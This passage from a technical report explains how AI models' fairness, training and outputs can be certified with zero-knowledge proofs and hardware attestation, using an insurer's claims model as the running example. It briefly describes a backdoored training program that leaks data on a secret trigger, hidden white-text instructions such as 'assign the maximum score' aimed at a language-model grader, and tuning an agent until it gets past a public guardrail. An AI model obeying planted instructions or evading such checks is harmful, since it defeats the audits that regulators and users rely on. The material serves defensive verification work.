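With 300 records from each group, that is about 99%. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 from each, which would make the chance of missing a shift of one percentage point about five in a billion. As with the spot checks above, the sample does not have to grow with the number of customers.

OATH took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to certify simple statistical models on a laptop, depending on the dataset, and the audit took about 84 minutes. Certifying an image-recognition network with 42.5 million parameters and auditing a million of its answers would take about 112 days of computing, estimated from the speed of an existing prover, compared with 17 years to prove every answer. Roughly 18,000 proofs of inference would take up almost all of the 112 days, so extra customers would add little time and a faster prover would save a lot. OATH could use a faster prover because it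 works with any proof system for inference.

The system assumes that the customers are real and that none of them collude with the insurer. Otherwise the insurer could invent a few hundred men with excellent claims and approve them all. Invented applicants create the same weakness in the visa lottery.

How the insurer gets below the limit also matters. OATH's certification phase sets a separate approval threshold for each group to bring the groups' results closer together. A woman and a man with identical scores may therefore receive different decisions.

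### A guarantee over a region of inputs

A man who has just had a claim denied may care less about average approval rates than about whether the model would have approved the same claim from a woman. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built certificates for this kind of question. If *x*\* is the customer's own case, the insurer proves that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every *x* whose distance from *x*\* is at most ε

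The distance ignores gender, so the certificate shows that anyone of either gender whose other details are within a distance ε of the customer's would get the same decision. A larger ε is a stronger guarantee.

Testing listed cases cannot establish this, because the region around *x*\* contains infinitely many possible cases. FairProof instead calculates the distance from *x*\* to the nearest point where the decision changes. Suppose a simple model uses two numbers from each file, *a* and *b*. It approves a woman's claim if 3*a* + 4*b* is below 20 and a man's if it is below 15. A customer has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so 3*a* + 4*b* is 10. The distance from that point to the women's boundary is (20 − 10)/√(3² + 4²) = 2, and the distance to the men's boundary is (15 − 10)/5 = 1. The certificate reports the smaller distance, 1, within which the model approves everyone.

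A neural network's boundary is more complicated, but FairProof handles networks whose only nonlinear step is to replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and follows a linear rule inside each one, so its boundary is made of flat pieces. The algorithm searches outwards from the customer's region until it reaches the nearest piece, and the proof covers every step of the search. To keep the proof short, the algorithm measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each piece. That distance is never more than the distance to the piece itself, so the certificate may understate the model's fairness but cannot overstate it.

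The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Yadav and colleagues tested only tiny networks. The largest had ten neurons between its input and output layers and, by Franzese and colleagues' count, 130 parameters. Generating each new customer's proof took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes on average, not counting work done in advance, and checking it took a few seconds.

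The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can break it. Somebody also has to decide what "close" means, for example whether a difference of $1,000 in the bill counts for as much as a year of age. Each certificate covers only the inputs close to one case, so ε may be much smaller for the next customer, even with the same model.

Zhang and colleagues' FairZK is meant to cover a whole population. Its proof uses the secret weights and public summary statistics, such as census figures, instead of test cases. The statistics give each group's average for each input and the furthest any member of the group lies from that average. For a model that only multiplies and adds, the difference between the groups' average scores follows from the input averages. If women's bills are 0.2 units lower on average and the model subtracts half a point per unit, women score 0.1 points higher on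 average. For a neural network, FairZK calculates how much each layer could amplify such differences and proves an upper limit on the final gap. It did this for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

Unlike a result on a fixed dataset, the limit is guaranteed to hold for any population that fits the statistics. But the statistics have to cover every member of each group, so one very large hospital bill can widen the permitted range and make the limit too loose to be useful.

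The limit also applies to average scores, which are not the same as approval rates if the insurer uses a threshold. If every woman scored 0.71 and every man 0.69, the average scores would differ by only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.7 the insurer would approve every woman and deny every man.

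## How can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A test certificate covers a finished model regardless of how it was trained, but some rules concern the training itself. A regulator might let the insurer train only on the files of patients who consented, or limit what the finished model can reveal about any one patient. To show that it complied, the insurer would need a proof of training, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model came from running a stated training procedure on committed data.

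### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The developer starts with random weights, or with those of an existing model, and repeats one step many times. It runs the model on a small batch of records, measures the error, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

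new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. For every batch, a proof of training has to cover running the model, computing the gradient and applying the update, while a proof of inference covers only running the model.

Allen and colleagues point out that training is also long and partly random, and that each step depends on the one before. The proofs therefore have to form a chain, each starting with the weights that the previous one ended with. Because the developer makes the random choices, such as the order of the records, it could keep trying orders until it found one that suited it. Each proof must also show that its batch came from the committed dataset, and training may go through that dataset dozens of times.

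Rounding does more damage in training than in inference. Suppose a proof system stores numbers in steps of 1/256. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of −0.3, a weight should rise by 0.003, which is about three quarters of a step. A system that rounds towards zero leaves the weight unchanged. If most updates are this small, the model hardly learns. Smaller steps solve the problem but make the proofs slower.

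### ZkAudit

In 2023 Garg and colleagues built proofs of training for small models such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, moved on to modern neural networks. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has two stages. In the first stage, the developer does the following:

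1. It commits to each training record and publishes the sorted list of commitments.
2. It uses public random numbers to fix the order in which training goes through the records. A developer that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour on particular inputs.
3. It trains the model and proves each step, one batch at a time.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

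In the second stage, an auditor names a function *F*. The developer calculates *F*(data, weights), publishes the result, and proves that it used the data and weights from the first stage. The auditor can name new functions long after the training, and the developer doesn't have to prove the training again. The developer can refuse a function, though, and surely would if it printed the training data.

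The team tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, a family of compact image classifiers. It rounded numbers to the nearest 1/32,768 instead of towards zero, and the resulting classifiers for skin diseases, flowers and cars came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. At that precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. At a precision of 1/4,096, proving took 47.5 seconds. The team ran the training in full but estimated the cost of proving it from timings like these.

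They priced three main kinds of audit:

| Audit | Model and training data | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Film recommender, 900,188 ratings | How high one film ranks among the others | $0.42 to within five percentage points, $10.59 to within one |
| Copyright | Flower classifier, 1,020 photographs | No training photograph closely resembles the copyright holder's | $108 |
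| Counterfactual | Film recommender, 900,188 ratings | How recommendations change if the inputs or training settings change | $8,456 |

The censorship audit compares the film with a random sample of others. By a standard formula, estimating a rank to within ε with 90% confidence requires ln(20)/(2ε²) samples, which is 600 for ε = 0.05 and 14,979 for ε = 0.01. The actual errors were smaller than ε, at 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points.

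The counterfactual audit costs the most because the developer trains the model twice and proves both runs. The other two prices appear to leave out the proof of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit, but their recommender is tiny. The copyright audit cost about ten cents per image, so auditing a billion images at that rate would cost around $100 million. Its result also depends on how similar two images must be to count as a match.

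### Proving a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

If ε is 0.55, replacing one patient's file makes any outcome at most 1.73 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ, so someone who studies the model can learn little about that patient.

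The definition concerns the training procedure, so an auditor can't confirm that the procedure meets it by examining one finished model. The auditor can attack the model to see what leaks, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. In one published case, attacks showed only that ε was at least 1.6, while the theory guaranteed only that it was at most 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the training program has a backdoor. The program behaves normally until someone uses a secret trigger, and then it outputs the training data, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't notice anything wrong.

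*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove that it trained a model with differentially private gradient descent. This method adds two steps to ordinary gradient descent. First, the developer shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a maximum length down to that length. If the maximum is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The developer then adds enough random noise to the batch's total gradient to mask any single record's contribution.

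Noise makes the model less accurate, so the insurer would be tempted to pick noise close to zero. The auditor can't pick it either, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. Instead, the insurer commits to a secret random string *k*, and the auditor replies with another random string *r*. All the randomness in the training then comes from *s* = *k* ⊕ *r*, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. If *k* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, *s* is 1101. Neither side can control *s*, only the insurer knows it, and the proof shows that the insurer used it.

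The team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After about 100 hours, it had a certified model with 91% accuracy and an ε of 0.55. After 4 hours, the accuracy was 80% and ε was 0.18. A lower ε is a stronger privacy guarantee, and ε rises during training because each step uses the private data again. To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers trained only a logistic regression, using features extracted by a network pre-trained on public images. Their software shuffles the records into batches, but the formula for ε assumes that each batch is an independent random draw. The certified ε is therefore not strictly justified, though they expect the fix to add almost no overhead.

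### From small networks to the largest training runs

*zkDL* (2023) reports a proving time of less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports 22 minutes per step for a network of that size, so proving 10,000 steps would take about five months. But its system folds each step's proof into the next, so the final proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training was.

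The total work of proving every training step still grows with the number of steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, avoid this by proving that the final weights are close to the best possible ones. This method suits simple models whose error has a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have.

*ZKBoost* (2026) presents proofs of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost is popular for the kind of tabular data that banks and insurers hold, so the insurer might not need a neural network.

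For large language models, researchers have mostly proved how a model was fine-tuned, meaning how a developer trained an existing model further. The researchers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on how many weights the developer adds. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

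Proving the training of a leading model from scratch would be far more expensive. By one estimate from 2025, it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that sampling could bring this down to a few percent. Under their proposal, the developer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines. Without the device, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The plan has three types of proof:

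- **Genesis proof.** After the developer has committed, the auditor picks random records from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed its description. This ties the description to a calculation on real hardware.
- **In-training step proof.** The auditor picks a step, a layer and a few thousand entries from the results. The developer reruns that step from saved weights and proves that the entries are correct and match the published hashes. The auditor repeats this many times during the run.
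- **Ex-ante attestation.** The developer commits in advance to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computation. Every step proof then includes a running total, which must stay below the limit. Despite the name, this is a zero-knowledge proof and not a hardware attestation.

By the formula for spot checks, a sample of 4,605 entries has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every error if 1% of entries are wrong, but less than a 0.5% chance of finding one if only one entry in a million is wrong. The auditor can also check only a fraction of the steps.

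Unlike FlashProve, the system would prove the GPU's own floating-point calculations instead of an integer version of them. The developer would therefore have to make its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. Fixing the order accounts for most of the projected overhead of about 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months.

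Both the overhead and the date are projections for a system that nobody has built. The estimate for fixed-order arithmetic comes from tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, and it could be too low for training on long texts. In one part of the gradient calculation, the overhead ranges from 23% to 82% and rises with the length of the text.

The plan also depends on 13 unsolved problems. Its authors consider proving the gradient calculation the riskiest, and say nobody has done it in zero knowledge for a million parameters or more. That can only be true of floating-point arithmetic, because *zkDL* and Abbaszadeh and colleagues reached 10 million in integer arithmetic. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, reinforcement learning after the main training, or runs spread over several data centres, all of which leading developers use.

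### Where the data came from

A proof of training takes the committed records as given. The insurer could invent patients, use files it had no right to, or include only patients from wealthy districts, and its proof would still be valid if it trained on those records exactly as promised.

The privacy certificate also does not cover changes made to the data before the commitment, as Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge. Differential privacy protects single rows, so if the insurer had copied one patient's file into five rows, the factor for that patient would rise from 1.73 to 1.73⁵, or nearly 16.

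Somebody other than the insurer has to vouch that the records are genuine. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people could sign their own records and the developer could prove that every record has a valid signature, but doing this efficiently is still an open problem. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves only that a language model's training data came from an approved source and does not cover the training procedure.

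Like the doctors' signatures on their verdicts, a hospital's signature would not show that the diagnosis in a file is right. The insurer must also prove that it converted the signed files into training data correctly, because it could otherwise drop inconvenient cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose combining ZkAudit with other proof systems for this step.

Whether the insurer may use a file is a legal question, and the answer may depend on consent forms or contracts outside the dataset. A proof can still help establish whether the insurer used the file. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a bank that suspects another company of training a model on its stolen customer records. Showing the records to an auditor could breach the customers' privacy again. Instead, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training,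 and the company later proves its training run. The protocol checks each training record against the bank's set without showing the auditor either dataset.

In tests on credit-card data, this check found every record that came from the bank and raised no false alarms. However, the company commits to its data separately for the training proof and the comparison, and nothing yet forces it to use the same data for both. The comparison also detects only exact matches, so changing a balance by one cent would probably hide a record.

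The regulator needs figures from outside the dataset to judge whether the data are representative. The insurer can prove that 12% of the patients in its committed files are over 70, but the regulator cannot tell whether that is too few without statistics about the people the insurer covers.

### Training runs that nobody declares

The insurer could train one model on permitted files, certify it, and secretly train another on forbidden ones. The proof about the first model would not show anything about the second.

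Inspectors could look for undeclared training runs of large models by comparing how much computation the hardware could have done with how much the certified runs used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In 30 days they can perform about 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly the EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the certified runs used 6 × 10²⁴, the operator still has to explain how the remaining capacity, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, was used.

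This works only if inspectors know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, and then checking every site with enough chips for a large training run. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for continuous on-site monitoring of all chip use at declared clusters. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the monitors could not adequately verify.

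*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared clusters through inspections, infrared satellite images, news reports and social media posts, and by checking data-centre designs for hidden rooms. A developer might still escape notice by splitting a training run among many small sites. If thousands of consumer devices could together train a powerful model, tracking specialised AI chips would not be enough.

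The insurance regulator could require a proof of inference with every decision. The insurer could still train a secret model, but it would have no valid proof to send whenever that model's output differed from the certified model's. Counting chips would not help, because a model that scores claims may be small enough to train on a laptop.

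## What can trusted hardware attest?

Instead of making a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer can run its ordinary software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave. The verifier then relies on the chip to isolate that software, sign an accurate record of it and keep the signing key secret.

### How remote attestation works

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key that it creates at start-up and that never leaves the chip, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. The manufacturer also builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from that secret. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise genuine signatures.

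For the insurer, call the claims software *f*, a customer's claim *x*, the secret weights *s* and the decision *r*. Remote attestation, as described by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, goes as follows:

1. The insurer loads *f* into the enclave, and the hardware computes its hash, *m* = H(*f*), which is called the measurement.
2. The insurer sends the enclave the weights *s*, which are not part of the measurement.
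3. The software computes the decision, *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
4. The software hashes the claim and the decision together, *d* = H(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs *m* and *d*.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, recomputes *d*, and compares *m* with the measurement expected for *f*.

If the insurer changed a line of the software, *m* would change. If it changed the decision afterwards, *d* would no longer match. But the insurer could still load a different model for every customer, because nothing in the record identifies the weights. To prevent this, *f* has to hash the weights too and include the hash in *d*, so that customers can compare it with the insurer's commitment.

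*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two further safeguards. The verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the insurer can't reuse an old record. The enclave also creates a pair of encryption keys at start-up and puts the public key in the signed record. The insurer encrypts its weights with that key, so only the measured software can read them.

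A matching measurement shows which software ran, but not that the software does what the insurer claims. A program that printed "95% agreement with doctors" regardless of what the model did would still get a valid signature. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore argues that attestation alone gives users too little evidence, unless they build and install all the software themselves on hardware that is correct and open to review. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for code that fakes results.

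The verifier also needs to know that the published code is what ran. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same measurement. One honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. The builds have to cover the operating system as well as the insurer's own program, but they can't cover the processor's firmware, because Intel and AMD keep it closed. The verifier has to trust those companies for the firmware.

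### A signed test score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used attestation to certify test scores and link them to later answers. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Prepare: enclaves often have too little memory for a large model, so the developer can have an enclave shrink it by storing the weights at lower precision. The enclave signs the hashes of the original and the smaller version.
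2. Audit: the developer sends a fresh enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. It signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the record in a public log.
3. Inference: another enclave reads the log and loads a model only if its hash matches the record. A user sends an encrypted question and receives an answer, with a signature covering the model, the question, the answer and the score.

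If the audited model gives a bad answer, the user has signed evidence to show a regulator. The insurer's customers could use their denials in the same way.

The protocol doesn't defend against attacks that only block messages, so a provider that runs the machine might keep a bad score out of the log. The auditor, who supplies the questions for every run, would notice the missing score. A subtler weakness is that the prepare step's signature shows where the smaller model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. If the insurer audits the smaller model and then uses the original to decide claims, the certified score doesn't belong to the model in use.

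The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, AWS. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; a set of news articles to summarise; and a set of user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies. The enclave had no GPU, so they stored the weights at 4 bits instead of 16.

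| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

With 500 questions, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 51.4% and 52.6%, so the enclave itself probably didn't make the answers worse. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger difference from the GPU version to lower precision and a different limit on text length.

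The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. By the prices in the table, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put this second figure at 21.7 in their summary, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's price to the GPU's.

### Attestation on GPUs

Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU. Newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. The enclave on the main processor checks a signed record from the GPU and then exchanges encrypted data with it.

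Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, ran all 57 subjects of MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B this way, without shrinking the model. The test took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without. Both runs used the protected mode, which also slows the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the mode reduces an H100's output by 4 to 8%, and by less when the GPU handles larger batches or longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger effect on two other models. The first token of an answer took 22 to 28% longer to arrive, and the machine produced 15 to 17% fewer tokens a second. Even with the largest of these slowdowns, attesting a long test would add less than a third to its running time.

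Attestation slows a single answer proportionally more than a long session. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed 43 seconds to produce one attested reply, compared with 15 seconds without attestation, because the enclave spent 27 seconds on hashing, mostly of the 15 GB model. In a session of 50 questions, the enclave had to hash the model only once, and attestation raised the total time from 227 seconds to 256.

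Enclaves can also attest training, but the training data may be too large for protected memory. The data then stays on an ordinary disk, where the insurer could swap a record after the enclave hashes the dataset but before it uses that record. Chantasantitam and colleagues have the enclave hash each record as it reads it and multiply all the hashes together modulo a large prime number. Training reads records in random order, but the order doesn't affect the product. For example, hashes of 3, 5 and 7 give 105 in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the enclave can detect whether anyone has rearranged the records on the disk.

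Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a large collection of books took 425 minutes with this method and 401 minutes without attestation. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 269 minutes when the smaller dataset fitted in protected memory, half a minute more than without attestation. By comparison, the zero-knowledge system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues takes many minutes to prove a single training step for a network with only 10 million parameters.

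### Keeping the questions secret as well

An enclave can hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the model from the auditor. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to see the questions.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this arrangement. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to keeping students from seeing an exam in advance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret, on an H100 in Google's cloud. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in the local context. The non-profit OpenMined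 supplied the software that coordinated the exchange. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, all of which were public.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code, which makes it hard for the other to check that the code won't send secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list. None of the listed functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, can send data anywhere.

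The pilot fell short of this design. Google's software used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, in part, not to read AVERI's questions.

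Trask and colleagues give no test scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can set up such a test, but not how safe the model is. They found that legal agreements and code review now limit such tests more than computing costs do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since shown interest in the method, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research agreement.

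### Proving that a guardrail ran

An enclave can attest any software, including the filters around a model. Agents are AI programs that plan tasks and use tools such as web search. An agent's developer may advertise a guardrail, a filter that screens messages or actions, and then leave it switched off. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail in the enclave, inside a wrapper program that all messages must pass through. The wrapper is the public software *f*, and the developer's own agent is the secret input *s*. A user who receives a signed reply can check that it went through the guardrail without seeing how the agent works.

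The team tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and producing each attestation took another tenth of a second. The enclave needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much to rent, though this was only 19 cents an hour instead of one.

To test the checks, the researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times. The verifier detected all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so the result mainly shows that the team implemented them correctly. The researchers did not attack the hardware.

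The guardrails themselves made many more mistakes. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so out of 1,000 unsafe messages it would catch about 540 and miss about 460, any of which could carry a valid certificate. Its precision was 0.59, so on a similar mix of messages those 540 correct warnings would come with about 375 false alarms.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the certificate as proof of safety. The guardrail makes errors, and a malicious developer can study its public code and keep trying until the agent's harmful replies get past it. The agent might also bypass the guardrail entirely if the wrapper has a security flaw.

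The experiments also used outside services for every language model call, including those to Llama Guard. The attestation covers the code that sent each request, but not the computer that answered it. Unless those services supply their own certificates, a user has to trust them to run the models they advertise.

### Attesting a judgment

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a problem much like the insurer's. A public agency uses a language model to help a panel score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but an unsuccessful applicant should be able to appeal.

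In Bicakci's design, which nobody has yet tested in practice, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric and instructions. For each application, the enclave signs a bundle that includes the evaluation, the time, the measurement of the model and rubric, and hashes of the original file and the text the model read. An appeal board can then check that the agency applied the approved rubric to the file the applicant sent, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

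Bicakci also lists what the bundle does not show. Three of the items carry over directly to the insurer:

- Model quality: a badly trained model gets the same valid signatures as a good one.
- Validity of the rubric: if the insurer's instructions are to deny any claim with a missing form, attestation shows only that the model received those instructions every time.
- Bias in the training data: if the model learned from past decisions that were unfair to patients from poor districts, it may repeat them in attested denials.

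The bundle also can't show that the hardware is sound, or that the agency removed every hidden instruction from an application. An applicant might write "assign the maximum score" in white text on a white page, which a person would miss but a language model would read. A clinic could do the same in a patient's file. The design strips out hidden text before the model reads it and records what was removed, but Bicakci expects some hidden instructions to get through.

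Someone also has to decide which hashes go on the approved list. An agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep it. For the insurer, that body could be the regulator.

### Attestation compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Neither kind of certificate can show that a rubric is sensible. They differ in how much computation they need, what they can handle, what they keep secret and whom the verifier has to trust. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues describe a choice between hardware that is fast and works with existing code, and proofs that avoid trusting hardware but require far more computation from the prover.

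| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a long test | Less than a third more time, in tests on one H100 | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time, with FlashProve |
| Scale | Attested fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights, but impractical for models of several terabytes | Inference with 400 billion parameters, but training only for much smaller models |
| Software | Almost any program, with its usual arithmetic | A calculation that the prover has rewritten as equations, usually with integers |
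| Secrecy | Can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer | Hides the model from the auditor, but the developer sees the questions |
| What the verifier trusts | The chip makers, their handling of keys, and the machine's physical security | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current hardware enclaves are generally unsuitable for running or training the largest models at scale. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of many GPUs. Zero-knowledge proofs have improved faster than some researchers expected. In April 2026 Bicakci judged that they took too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later FlashProve handled one with 400 billion, though only for short requests.

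The two methods also put secrets at risk in different ways. A developer can make a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the weights anywhere. With attestation, the weights may go to a machine in someone else's data centre, where a flaw in the chip could expose them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each verifier can choose which maker to trust. But every extra machine holds a copy of the model and the questions, and one faulty chip would be enough to leak them.

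How far a verifier can trust an attestation depends heavily on who owns the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that faking a result would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. But Amazon is both the cloud company and the chip maker for the AWS enclaves that Schnabl, Jin and their colleagues used. If the insurer ran the enclave in its own building, the party with a reason to cheat would also have physical access to the chip.

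The insurer could combine the two methods by attesting every decision and making zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample, provided it always used the integer version of its model. If it had forged the attestations for 1% of its decisions, a few hundred proofs would probably expose the forgery, as with the spot checks on providers.

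## What must hold for a certificate to be true?

Suppose the regulator's software accepts the insurer's certificate that its model approves women's and men's claims at similar rates. Before treating that statement as true, the regulator has to assume that:

- nobody has a practical way to break the mathematics behind the commitments, proofs and signatures;
- the equations in the proof describe the model and the property that the insurer named;
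- the software that checks the certificate has no bug that would let a false one through;
- if the certificate is an attestation, the chip isolates programs as promised and nobody else has its signing key.

Researchers have found failures of all four kinds since 2025.

### The mathematics

Cryptographers usually argue that a proof system is secure by showing that anyone who could forge a proof could also solve some other problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to solve them.

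Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a successful attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published it in July. The attack affected no production system, so nobody had to repair a working service or withdraw signatures.

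A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any one program, so fixing them means moving to different algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, do not share the flaws.

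The joint statement names no algorithm. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people in a post to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If Prince is right, the news matters for audit by proof, because many proof systems and attestation signatures use elliptic curves. FlashProve doesn't use them, and its security rests on a hash function called BLAKE2, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). The joint statement supports only the conclusion that some widely used cryptography is weaker than people believed, so it is not evidence that hash-based proofs are secure.

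The new standards are not beyond doubt. Anthropic has reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards, though independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

A verifier can't tell from Anthropic and OpenAI's statement how far back to distrust certificates that rely on the affected algorithms. If forging had become possible on a known date, a certificate that an independent party recorded earlier would still be good evidence. But the companies say that the weaknesses have always existed, and they are not publishing exactly when they found them.

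Breaking an encryption scheme could also expose secrets encrypted earlier. In a notice quoted by Tsai, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. If the insurer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave in someone else's data centre, an eavesdropper could store them until the encryption can be broken.

### The arithmetic

Most zero-knowledge proofs cover an integer version of a model. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which multiplies each number by a large scaling factor and keeps a nearby integer. A proof of inference still holds for the integer version, but a guarantee over a region of inputs, such as FairProof's, assumes exact arithmetic.

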